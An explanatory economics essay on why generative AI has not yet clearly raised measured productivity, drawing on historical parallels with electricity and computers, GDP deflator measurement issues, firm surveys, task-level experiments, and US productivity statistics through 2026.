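Factories first used electric motors in 1883, and productivity surged in the 1920s, nearly 40 years later. The first mass-market personal computers went on sale in 1977, 18 years before productivity growth revived. There are good reasons to expect AI to take less time than either.

David and Wright put the most stress on the survival of serviceable old factories in explaining the delay with electricity, but this cause applies only weakly to AI. An office can start using a chatbot without new wiring or a new building, since its staff already have computers and phones and the firm can pay by the month. Adoption has been correspondingly faster. About three years after ChatGPT's launch, 69% of the surveyed firms used some form of AI, while motors supplied only a quarter of factory power 26 years after their first use. The two figures measure different things,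 since a firm that uses AI just once a week still counts as a user, but the contrast is too large to dismiss.

Nicholas Bloom, one of the survey's authors, told Gao that people use AI more often outside work than at work, and that small firms and the self-employed are adopting it faster than large firms. Computers spread in the opposite order, from large firms to small ones and from work to home. Many employees have therefore already taught themselves the basics of AI, and small firms have fewer layers of management to reorganise.

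AI models have also improved quickly since the executives were surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026, and can now complete much longer tasks on their own. A model that completes a whole task may require less reorganisation than one that helps with a single step. But rapid improvement can also delay gains, because a manager who redesigns a department around this year's model may have to do it again next year, and some will prefer to wait.

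The argument for a long delay is that firms have to make changes that better models can't make for them. Managers have to decide who is responsible when AI makes a mistake, retrain staff and give up familiar procedures. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Gao that managers sometimes have a personal stake in keeping things as they are. Engineers behaved similarly with electricity, and some still defended group drive in 1926, decades after the first factories had put a motor on each machine.

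Regulation can slow firms further. In a later note, summarised by the AI news site The Decoder, Slok argued that hospitals, banks, energy companies and drug makers must overhaul their processes and meet privacy rules before they benefit. He warned that shares in many AI companies would fall sharply if the gains took five years instead of five months, though he presented this as a scenario rather than a forecast. Even five years would be less time than firms took to benefit from electricity.

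In Bloom's reading of history, major technologies have almost no effect in their first five years and usually need ten years or more to change the whole economy substantially. He adds that many people expect generative AI to break this pattern and deliver large gains within five years.

The first five years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 end in late 2027, and the first ten in late 2032. The survey found little effect after three years, as Bloom's history would lead us to expect, but a technology that was going to fail would produce the same result. The executives expect AI to add about 0.5% a year to productivity by the end of 2028, which would be early by historical standards.

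The starting date is also debatable. American factories were using machine learning well before 2022, and for them the ten years may be nearly over. For generative AI, a delay of five to ten years seems more likely than one of 20 or 40, because firms can get the technology itself quickly and cheaply. If firms that reorganised early still showed no advantage by the early 2030s, it would be hard to keep arguing that the gains were only delayed.

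## Output that the statistics miss

Some economists think computers had already produced gains by 1987 but statisticians failed to count them. The accounts may have left out spending on new processes. They may also have missed gains because of the way statisticians convert spending into a quantity of output, which could hide gains from AI too.

### How a price index can hide output

Nobody can add haircuts to lorries, so statisticians add up spending and then divide it by a price index, called a deflator, to remove inflation:

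real output = spending ÷ price deflator

If a product improves while its price stays the same, buyers get more for their money and the deflator should fall. Suppose a company sells 1,000 computers a year at $2,000 each. The next year it charges the same price for computers that are 25% better.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, improvement left out | Year 2, improvement counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
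| Price deflator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Real output | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Hours worked | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Output per hour | $100 | $100 | $125 |

The correct deflator is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.80. If statisticians leave it at 1.00, they record no productivity growth in a year when productivity rose by 25%.

It is hard to judge whether a computer is 25% better. Statisticians can estimate this by comparing the prices of models on sale at the same time, which shows how much buyers pay for extra speed or memory. In *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, the text of a 1994 lecture, Griliches (1998) recalled that until 1986 the US accounts treated computer prices as unchanged. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, then introduced a price index based on such comparisons, and the index fell by about 15% a year. This change produced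 about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s.

### Computers in sectors that are hard to measure

Griliches thought that similar errors remained in much of the economy. He called farming, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities reasonably measurable, because their output is fairly easy to count, but not construction, trade, finance, government and other services. The measurable sectors' share of US output fell from 48.7% in 1947 to 30.9% in 1990.

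Over three-quarters of the investment in computers had gone to the hard-to-measure sectors. Griliches concluded that the effects were probably real but "largely invisible in the data". Cash machines, for example, saved bank customers a lot of time that nobody recorded as output.

Statisticians undercounted output even in the measurable sectors. A patient who switched to a generic drug got the same medicine for about half the price, but statisticians treated the generic as a separate product. The price index therefore didn't record the saving as a price cut, and the drop in spending looked like a drop in the drug industry's output.

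The shift towards services can't explain the slowdown by itself. Suppose statisticians had always understated growth in the hard-to-measure sectors by two percentage points a year. Those sectors grew from 51.3% to 69.1% of output, so the national error would have grown by:

(0.691 − 0.513) × 2 = 0.36 percentage points

That is about a quarter of the slowdown, even if we compare the first and last years of a 43-year period. For measurement error to explain the rest, the errors within those sectors must also have grown. Computers could have caused this if they improved services in ways that no price index recorded.

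### Why the error had to grow

In *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power* (1988), Baily and Gordon had already looked for measurement errors that grew after 1973, since only those could explain a slowdown. They pointed out that such an error must also affect national output. If statisticians understate the output of railway freight, they overstate the output of the firms that use it, and the national total stays the same.

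Baily and Gordon found many errors, but few that met both conditions. Supermarkets, for example, stocked 2,200 items in 1950 and about 17,500 in 1985, and the deflators did not adjust for the wider choice. But the range grew faster in the earlier decades, so counting it would not shrink the slowdown.

Air travel did meet both conditions. The official index of air fares almost tripled between 1972 and 1986, although the fares that passengers actually paid rose by only about 60%. Statisticians had left out discount fares. But air travel and business services together made up only 4.1% of output as consumer purchases, so even an error of three percentage points a year in both would matter little:

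0.041 × 3 = 0.12 percentage points

Baily and Gordon guessed that further research might raise this to 0.2 points. They added about 0.3 points for changes in the skills of the workforce, which the standard figures for hours worked leave out. Their total of 0.5 points was about a third of the 1.6-point slowdown, and most of it came from the adjustment for skills rather than from uncounted output.

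Better measurement can also make growth appear to speed up. Gordon (1999), in *Has the "New Economy" Rendered the Productivity Slowdown Obsolete?*, named improved deflators as one of three reasons for the rebound after 1995, along with the economic boom and the surge in computer manufacturing. The paradox may therefore have appeared to end partly because the statistics changed.

### Smartphones and the slowdown after 2004

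The argument came up again when productivity growth fell in the mid-2000s, just as people began to use smartphones and free online services. Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, tested whether uncounted benefits from these products could explain the fall. If US productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. Syverson's 2016 working paper gives the detailed calculations.

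He then compared this sum with estimates of what the internet was worth to consumers beyond what they paid for it. Most came to less than 5% of the missing output. The largest, which put a generous value on people's leisure time, came to $842 billion, or less than a third.

The real output of industries that make digital products grew by 64% between 2004 and 2015. Syverson also calculated that it would have had to grow almost fivefold to account for all the missing output. Productivity also slowed in 29 of the 30 countries he examined, and the slowdown was no larger in countries where more homes had broadband or where digital industries were bigger.

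His last test used national income, which should equal national output. If companies were paying staff to make products they gave away, recorded income would exceed recorded output. Income did exceed output, but the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and came from high profits rather than wages.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, corrected the official figures using better price indexes for computers, communications equipment and software, and made allowances for online shopping and faster internet connections. The corrections raised measured labour productivity growth after 2004, but they raised it more in 1995–2004, when American factories made far more of the world's computers, so the slowdown became slightly larger.

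The corrections changed TFP even less. Computers are an output of the firms that make them and an input for the firms that buy them, so counting them properly raises both measured output and measured input.

Byrne and colleagues agreed that free online services are valuable, but did not think most of that value belonged in GDP. They compared it to the pleasure of watching television or playing football with one's children. People produce these benefits with their own free time, and they have never been included in the national accounts.

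Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, disagreed with the general view that the official figures were roughly right. He believed the official average growth of 2.0% a year over sixty years was too low, perhaps by a lot. Even if he was right, the slowdowns would still be real as long as statisticians missed a similar amount of growth throughout the period.

### Where AI's output could go missing

One of Baily and Gordon's tests is whether an error in measuring output is new. Errors caused by generative AI meet this test more easily than those caused by computers did, because hardly anyone used generative AI before late 2022.

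The Brookings article *Counting AI* describes several ways the national accounts could miss AI's output. Software companies add AI features to existing products without raising the price, and software deflators are often too broad or too slow to capture the improvement. Many people also use free AI tools.

How much a free tool distorts GDP depends on who uses it. If a student plans a holiday with a free chatbot, the benefit falls outside GDP, like the benefits of a free search engine. If an accountant uses the same chatbot to prepare more tax returns, GDP includes the extra returns. If she instead prepares the same number with fewer mistakes and charges the same fee, her clients are better off, but the deflator for accountancy will probably not fall, so real GDP will miss the improvement. Professional services, which were among the hardest sectors to measure in 1994, are now among the heaviest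 users of AI.

The measurement error would have to be very large to hide a productivity boom. One percent of US output is roughly $300 billion, so to hide one percentage point of annual growth, uncounted output would have to grow by about $300 billion every year. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates the output of the entire US AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025.

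They also estimate that the sector's output grew by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality, because of new data centres, more efficient chips and, above all, better algorithms. Growth of 2,600% means that output multiplied by 27. If AI's share of GDP was about 0.8% throughout, the usual growth-accounting formula, which uses logarithms, gives a contribution of:

0.008 × ln 27 = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

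That is more than the whole economy's recent growth rate of about 2% a year, and it is probably far too high as an estimate of missing GDP. Firms buy much of this AI to make other things, so their recorded output already includes part of its value. And an algorithm that produces the same answer with a tenth of the computing power does not make the answer ten times as useful. Statisticians would have to decide what a unit of AI is worth to its user, and small differences in that decision could change the result greatly.

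### The search for AI in the US accounts

US statisticians record payments for AI services under software or data processing, so the lack of a separate line for AI in the national accounts does not by itself make GDP too low. They count the output but cannot tell how much of it was AI. In June 2026 the BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced that the bureau would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year.

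Two BEA economists, Highfill and Samuels (2026), looked for AI's effects indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. They ranked 19 sectors by the share of businesses that used AI in 2022, then tested whether industries in the top quarter had grown differently from the rest in 2022 and 2023, compared with the years back to 1998.

In their main estimate, TFP growth in the industries that used AI most was about two percentage points a year higher than it would otherwise have been. Labour productivity growth was about one point higher, though the evidence for that was weaker. If AI caused these differences, its effects were already visible in official data, so there is less reason to think statisticians were missing them.

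The result depends heavily on which year's AI use determines the sector ranking. When Highfill and Samuels used 2018 instead of 2022, neither productivity effect was statistically significant. The top groups for the two years differ by only one sector. Both include information, professional services, property and rental, and company management, but the 2018 group has finance where the 2022 group has education. The result is weak evidence about AI because replacing one sector is enough to remove its statistical significance.

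The size of the main estimate is also hard to believe. Only 5.2% of businesses said they used AI in 2022, and a sector needed a rate of 7.1% to reach the top quarter. If AI users produced a tenth of an industry's output, their TFP would have to grow about 20 percentage points a year faster to raise the industry's TFP growth by two points. The method also assumes that other events affected both groups of industries equally, which is doubtful given the recovery and high inflation after the pandemic. Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary.

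In a follow-up paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found that prices had risen about two percentage points a year more slowly in the industries that used AI most, though they don't claim that AI caused the difference. The result also held with the 2018 ranking. But in these accounts, higher TFP growth means slower price growth whenever input prices stay the same, so the result is not independent support for the productivity estimate.

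### Falling prices and developers' revenue

In his February note for Apollo, Slok contrasted the falling price of language models with the high prices that early computer makers could charge. If competition pushes AI prices towards zero, developers may earn little even if AI's real output is large.

Suppose developers halve the price of a subscription and sell 50% more of them.

| | Before | After | Change |
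|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 1 million | 1.5 million | +50% |
| Yearly price | $240 | $120 | −50% |
| Developers' revenue | $240 million | $180 million | −25% |
| Real output, at the old price | $240 million | $360 million | +50% |

If AI developers halve their prices and real output rises by half, their revenue falls by a quarter. A deflator that follows the price cut will record the rise in output correctly. Customers gain what the developers lose, since a firm that pays less for AI either earns more or charges its own customers less. Competition therefore affects who benefits from AI much more than whether the economy benefits. The statistics do miss output when a service becomes free, because there is then no spending to deflate.

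The contrast with computers is also less sharp than Slok suggests. Baily and Gordon report that the official quality-adjusted price index for computers fell by 14% a year from 1969 to 1987. Computer makers may have had high profit margins, but their customers got more for their money every year. Competition has not stopped AI developers from growing, either. Carollo and colleagues found that these developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

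### Why the executives' answers need another explanation

Errors in measuring national output can't explain why 89% of firms in the executive survey reported that AI had no effect on their productivity. The executives were judging sales per employee at their own firms, which doesn't require a price deflator. If AI had let an insurer's staff sell many more policies, its managers could have seen the increase in their own accounts, even if official statistics missed it.

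Executives could miss some gains from AI. If a consultancy uses AI to write better reports for the same fee, its sales per employee stay the same, and its finance director could reasonably answer "no impact". National statisticians would probably miss the improvement too.

Executives could also miss gains that the national figures record. Suppose every translation agency adopts AI, each employee translates twice as many pages, and competition halves the price of a page. Revenue per employee stays the same, so an executive who checks the accounts would see no change. Statisticians who track the price of a page would record a doubling of output per worker. If AI helped slow price rises in the industries that use it most, customers may already have received gains that the executives did not report.

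## Gains in tasks that do not reach the firm's results

Experiments show that people finish many tasks much faster with AI, yet 89% of firms in the executive survey reported no effect on sales per employee. The gains seem to be lost before they reach the firm's accounts. With computers, by contrast, economists found large gains at the firms that bought them, but little sign of those gains in national figures.

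### Large returns at firms that bought computers

In *Paradox Lost?* (1996), Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied 367 large American firms from 1987 to 1991, just after Solow's remark. They estimated how much more a firm produced when it had more computers, allowing for its other equipment and staff. An extra dollar of computer capital was associated with about 81 cents of extra output a year. They concluded that the paradox had disappeared by 1991, at least among these firms.

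The 81% is a gross return. By Oliner and Sichel's method, a firm needed a net return of about 4%, plus 30% for depreciation and, in the early 1990s, about 15% for falling prices:

4% + 30% + 15% = 49%

That leaves about 32 cents on the dollar that ordinary costs don't explain. Part of it may have been the return on training and redesign, which firms paid for but did not record as capital. Well-managed firms may also have bought more computers.

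Even returns this high would not have changed the national figures much, because firms owned so few computers.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, reached a less favourable conclusion by comparing industries instead of firms. They followed 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 and ranked them by the share of investment spent on computers. Computers initially appeared to raise productivity, as output per worker grew about 10% more per decade in industries one standard deviation higher on this measure.

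Almost all of that came from the industries that made computers. Among the other 359 industries, heavy users of computers gained an edge of at most a few percent in the late 1990s and had lost it by 2009. A different measure, based on factories' use of 17 advanced technologies such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, showed a better result for the 1980s and 1990s but no further gain after 1999.

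Acemoglu and colleagues also asked why output per worker had risen in the industries that used computers heavily. In the 1990s, these industries' output fell relative to other industries, but their employment fell faster, which raised output per worker. If computers had cut costs, these industries should have sold more.

The study covers only manufacturing industries, and foreign competition unrelated to computers may have shrunk some of them. It would also miss any gain that reached all industries equally. Its results still give reason to doubt that the returns Brynjolfsson and Hitt found at individual firms added up to similar gains for whole industries.

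### Early experiments and the "nearly 40%"

The best-known evidence on AI comes from studies of particular tasks, and much of it involves models that are now several generations old. Rinehart (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reviewed these studies for a US Senate committee in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant that predated ChatGPT. The company introduced it in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour. Novices and less skilled agents gained about 34%, while the most experienced gained little.

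Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated workers in an online experiment published in 2023. Those with access to ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher.

Rogelberg cited a similar number in *Fortune*, writing that "MIT researchers" had claimed in 2023 that AI could improve a worker's performance by nearly 40%. Noy and Zhang were at MIT, but their 40% was a reduction in time. Rogelberg's wording closely matches Somers's article for MIT's management school, *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers' productivity*, which is about a different experiment.

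*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports that experiment. Only one of its nine authors works at MIT. Four are at Harvard, and three were at Boston Consulting Group, whose consultants took part in the experiment.

The researchers randomly assigned the 758 consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to use it. One set of consultants had to invent a shoe and plan its launch. The "nearly 40%" is the rise in graders' scores for this work, which was 38% with GPT-4 alone and 42.5% with GPT-4 and the overview. The improvement is about 32% in the version published in 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Consultants with AI also completed 12% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster.

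A higher score doesn't necessarily mean more output. If a grader gives one plan 4 out of 10 and another 5.5, the second scores 38% higher, but a client may not pay 38% more for it.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's three brands deserved investment. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, by making the numbers and the interview notes support different brands. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the short training overview. The overview had improved the shoe plans but made this result worse, apparently because consultants trusted the tool more than they should have.

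### Later experiments

Rinehart's review also covers more recent trials, which used better tools and more varied work.

| Work | Participants | Year | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company | 2024 | 26% more tasks completed |
| Programming on familiar projects | 16 experienced open-source developers | 2025 | 19% more time per task |
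| Office work | 7,137 workers at 66 firms | 2025 | 31% less time on email among those who used the tool |
| Legal tasks | 137 law students | 2026 | 50–130% higher productivity on five of six kinds of task |

Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues published the legal trial in April 2026. They tested two tools: one that looked up legal sources before answering, and an early reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps. The tools sped up the work and improved its quality on at least four of the six tasks. In a 2023 trial that Schwarcz ran with other colleagues, GPT-4 had also made law students faster, but it had improved their reasoning only slightly and unevenly. The reasoning model in the newer trial was already out of date when the results appeared.

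The 16 developers in the trial estimated afterward that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually added 19%. The trial is small, but it shows that people can honestly report a gain they didn't have, so surveys can overstate AI's benefits.

### How 30% becomes 3%

Even a large, genuine gain in one task shrinks when we average it over a whole job. Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week and spends 10% of that time, or four hours, writing reports. AI cuts the writing time by 30%:

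0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

The employee saves 3% of the week, or 1.2 hours. Whether the firm gains depends on what happens to that time.

| How the employee uses the 1.2 hours | Effect on the employee's sales |
|---|---|
| All on extra work that customers buy | about +3% |
| Half on extra work that customers buy | about +1.5% |
| On breaks, or polishing that nobody pays for | none |

If only four in ten employees write reports, the firm gains 1.2% in the best case and 0.6% in the middle case. An executive would struggle to notice either gain among ordinary changes in sales.

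Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to employment records. AI chatbots were already widespread, and many employers encouraged their use. Workers saved an average of 2.8% of their time, about an hour in a 37-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or employment in any of the occupations, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects.

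The study shows that AI saved far less time in ordinary work than in the experiments, at least with the chatbots of that time. It does not show that the saved hour was wasted, because firms could have turned it into extra output and kept the proceeds as profit, leaving pay and employment the same.

Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker found the same contrast in American companies' fourth-quarter results, according to *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Walker found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy. But among companies that quantified the gain from a particular use of AI, the median reported gain was about 30%, mainly in customer support and software development.

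Those companies are a select group, since firms with disappointing results have little reason to announce them. In the S&P 500, 70% of management teams discussed AI with investors, but only 10% quantified its effect on a particular use and 1% quantified its effect on earnings. Their 30% gain is about twice the 14% found in the customer-support study, though it is closer to the 26% found for programmers, and the tools have improved since then.

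The 30% figure could be accurate and still be consistent with Walker's national result. If customer-support staff and programmers make up about 3% of all workers and earn average wages, a 30% gain for all of them would raise national output once, by about 0.9%. Spread over three years, that is about 0.3% a year, too little to stand out in national data.

Dilution can reduce a gain of 30% to one of 3%, but it does not explain why executives reported an average of only 0.29% over three years. Part of the difference arises because the Danish study was limited to occupations where AI is especially useful, so the average for a whole workforce would be lower. The rest must come from what firms do with the time saved, or from executives failing to notice a gain.

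### Executives who see gains without the revenue

The second American survey of executives, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked about several steps between AI and revenue. John Graham and his co-authors surveyed chief financial officers and other senior financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. The March 2026 version reports 748 responses, and the May revision reports 734. The median firm had 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026.

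Executives estimated how much AI had changed output per worker at their firm. They also gave separate estimates for revenue and for employment, and from these Graham and his co-authors calculated a second productivity figure:

implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

| Average gain credited to AI | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives perceived it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
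| Implied by their revenue and employment estimates | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The perceived gain in 2025 was three times the implied one, a gap the paper calls a "productivity paradox". Both figures come from the same executives' opinions, not from company accounts, although the paper's March abstract describes the smaller one as "measured".

Graham and his co-authors think that revenue follows with a delay. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, they point out that the perceived gain for 2025 closely matches the implied gain for 2026 in all four groups of industries, as it would if revenue arrived a year later. The match is suggestive, but the 2026 figure is a forecast, and executives who overrate what AI has done may also overrate the revenue it will bring. The survey can confirm the delay only if the same firms report the extra revenue in 2026.

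The distinction between output and revenue also helps reconcile the result with *Firm Data on AI*, where most executives reported no gain. Its question was about sales per employee, which is closer to the implied figure than to the perceived one. Still, American executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported only 0.24% over three years, compared with 0.6% in 2025 alone in the other survey. The two surveys used different samples and questions, and asking separately about revenue and jobs may have led executives to consider effects they would otherwise have ignored.

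Extra capital per worker (capital deepening) accounted for only about 15% of the implied productivity growth, whereas in the 1990s it was roughly as important as TFP growth. Most firms pay for AI by subscription, which *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), summarizing the same survey, describes as renting intangible capital from the companies that supply it. A firm can subscribe long before it has worked out how to earn anything from AI.

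The survey results also suggest which uses bring in revenue. Among firms that had invested in AI, those that considered new or better products an important reason for investing reported implied gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025, as did those that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs did no better than others. These are correlations among about 350 firms, and the listed reasons and industry together explain only 6% of the differences in their gains. Still, they fit the arithmetic of the 1.2 hours saved, since gains were larger where firms used AI for something they could sell.

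### Evidence of gains at whole firms

In *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues examined more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment, which contradicts the view that AI has done almost nothing for firms. Medium-sized and large firms gained most, while small firms had no statistically significant gain. Firms that spent more on software and training also gained more.

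The researchers predicted each European firm's AI adoption from the adoption of similar American firms, to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of good firms to adopt it first. This works only if American adoption is unrelated to other causes of productivity growth in Europe. That condition would not hold for an industry that was growing quickly in both Europe and America for reasons unrelated to AI.

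The European estimate of 4% is also hard to reconcile with the executives' answers. If the 69% of surveyed firms that use AI had each gained 4%, the average gain would be about 2.8%, nearly ten times what the executives reported. Executives may be missing most of the gain, or the European estimate may be too high. I think the true gain is somewhere between the two estimates, but neither study shows where.

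### Time spent checking AI's work

Frey argues that computers saved time in a way that AI cannot, because people could replace a slow method with a fast one. A spreadsheet could spread a typing error through a budget, and a search engine could return irrelevant pages, but neither made up figures or sources. AI writes the report or code itself, and its errors can look plausible, so someone who knows the subject has to check the work. Frey calls the time this takes a "verification tax".

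Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to write a memo by hand, while AI drafts it in five.

| Time spent checking | Total time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 75% |
| 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 50% |
| 55 minutes | 60 minutes | none |
| 65 minutes | 70 minutes | −17% |

A faster model would hardly help this lawyer, because drafting already takes only five minutes. The time it takes to be sure of the result matters more.

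Frey's theory explains why results differ so much between kinds of work. Customer-support questions are fairly standard and bad answers are easy to spot, so agents gained 14%. The 16 experienced developers lost time because they had to review and correct code for complicated projects. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing in which opposing lawyers had found invented citations. Frey adds that errors do more damage when AI systems act on their own, for example by moving money or changing code. If firms hire fewer juniors, they may eventually run short of people who can check the work.

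There are several good replies to this argument. Firms already check people's work, and a partner who reads a junior lawyer's memo may not spend longer on one drafted by AI. Only the extra checking reduces the gain from AI. Computers needed checking too, since programs had bugs and websites were often less reliable than library books.

Checking AI output can also come to take less work. Programmers can run automatic tests, and the legal tool that looked up sources produced fewer invented citations. Law students using the two newer tools worked much faster and usually produced better work, which suggests that checking doesn't always use up all the time saved. Frey's main example of a loss, the trial with 16 developers, used tools from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

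However, the experiments may understate the time needed to check AI output. Students in a trial don't have to answer to a judge or a client for a false citation, so they have less reason to check every one. Frey's argument is most convincing for work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. It is a weaker explanation for the economy as a whole, because mistakes in much office work are minor and easy to spot.

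### Bottlenecks and spare time

A firm can also lose the gain at the next step of the process. Suppose an insurer's staff can register 100 claims a day, assess 60 and pay 80. The insurer settles 60 a day because assessment is the slowest step. If AI doubles the number staff can register, the insurer still settles 60. If AI instead doubles the number they can assess, the insurer settles only 80, because staff can't pay more than that.

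A bottleneck of this kind appeared in the experiment at 66 firms. Workers who used AI spent much less time on email and finished shared documents faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. One person can change how they write emails, but shortening a meeting takes everyone's agreement.

At the National Bank of Slovakia, Aleš Maršál and Patryk Perkowski randomly gave some staff access to generative AI. People in routine jobs had some of the largest individual gains, but AI was less effective on the routine tasks themselves. Using a simulation, the researchers calculated that the bank could raise its total output by more than 7% by moving staff to tasks that suited them better with AI. The bank would have had to change people's jobs to achieve this, the kind of slow reorganisation that delayed the gains from electricity.

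Employees may also keep the time they save. Someone who finishes a report early can start another or work at a gentler pace, and a manager may never know. The gentler pace makes the employee better off without changing the firm's sales. In the household study that Rogelberg cites, people who finished online chores faster spent the saved time on leisure, though this is weak evidence of what people do at work.

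Firms cannot easily turn small time savings into lower costs. If every employee saves 3% of the week, it takes about 33 employees to free up the hours of one full-time job, and those 33 may have different skills and work in different departments. The simplest way to benefit from the saved time is to leave vacancies unfilled, and Goldman Sachs found some sign of this. Companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce cut job openings by 12% over a year, compared with 8% for all companies. However, the bank found no statistically significant link between AI adoption and employment overall.

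### Sales taken from rivals

Some gains show up in a firm's accounts but add nothing to national output, because the firm has taken sales from its competitors. Suppose two estate agencies each sell 100 homes a year. One starts using AI to answer enquiries within a minute and wins 20 sales from the other, but together they still sell 200 homes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Homes sold by the agency with AI | 100 | 120 |
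| Homes sold by the agency without AI | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

A researcher who compared the two agencies would find that the one with AI was 50% more productive, even though together they sell no more homes than before. If both executives answered a survey, the one using AI would report a large gain. The other might report no effect, since that agency doesn't use AI, and the average of their answers would then show a gain that did not exist.

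This could help explain the gap in the computer era. Brynjolfsson and Hitt compared firms, so their 81% may include sales that computer users won from others. Acemoglu and colleagues compared whole industries, where such transfers between direct competitors cancel out, and found much less.

Firms that use AI well can take sales from rivals, which makes their results look better than the national figures. Rivalry therefore cannot explain why most executives see no gain from AI, but it may matter more as adoption spreads. Graham and his co-authors found the clearest gains at firms that use AI to improve products and reach customers. A better product can create new sales, while better advertising may only move existing sales between firms. If much of the revenue executives expect in 2026 comes from their competitors, many could be right about their own firms while national productivity barely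 rises.

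## US productivity growth since ChatGPT

US labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Solow wrote during a long period of weak growth, but by 2026 growth had risen. Economists disagreed about whether AI had contributed to the rise.

### The official record

The figures below cover nonfarm business and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a release published in March.

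| Growth, % | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 2.5 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| 2023 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Productivity growth averaged 2.4% a year in the three years after ChatGPT's release, but starting from 2022 makes growth look stronger than it was. In 2020 lockdowns closed restaurants, hotels and other businesses with low output per hour, which sharply raised the average for everyone still at work. Much of that increase disappeared as these businesses hired again, most visibly in 2022, when hours grew faster than output. Starting from 2020 therefore makes growth look too weak, and the five years in the table average only 1.5%. The 2.2% figure is fairer because it starts in the last quarter of 2019, before the lockdowns.

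It also equals the average since 1947. Syverson (2026), in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, calculates that ten years of growth at 2.2% instead of 1.5% would leave GDP per person 7% higher. He considers that substantial but not unusual, since productivity grew nearly 3% a year in the revival after 1995.

Productivity growth was uneven in 2026. It slowed to an annualised 0.3% in the first quarter, a downward revision reported in RTTNews' *U.S. Q1 Labor Productivity, Costs Growth Revised Lower*. It then rose to 2.1% in the second quarter and 3.6% in the third, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), a news agency's account of the official release. Productivity grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter.

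### Why one quarter proves little

Output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, which means it rose by 0.9% in three months. Annualising multiplies a quarter's growth, and any error in it, by about four. If statisticians had overstated output by 0.25%, the true annualised rate would be 2.6%.

US productivity growth fell from 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Firms did not adopt AI and then abandon it within those six months, so most of the drop must have had other causes.

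Revisions can also change productivity without any news about output. Once a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its survey of employers using tax records that cover nearly every job. In March 2026 this correction lowered its estimate of hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Its estimate of output stayed the same:

productivity growth ≈ output growth − growth in hours

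The correction lowered hours but left output unchanged, so measured productivity rose. The bureau raised its figure for 2024 from 2.8% to 3.0%. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) had reported the figure as 2.7% a year earlier. The average since late 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, partly because of the same correction. The new figures are probably more accurate.

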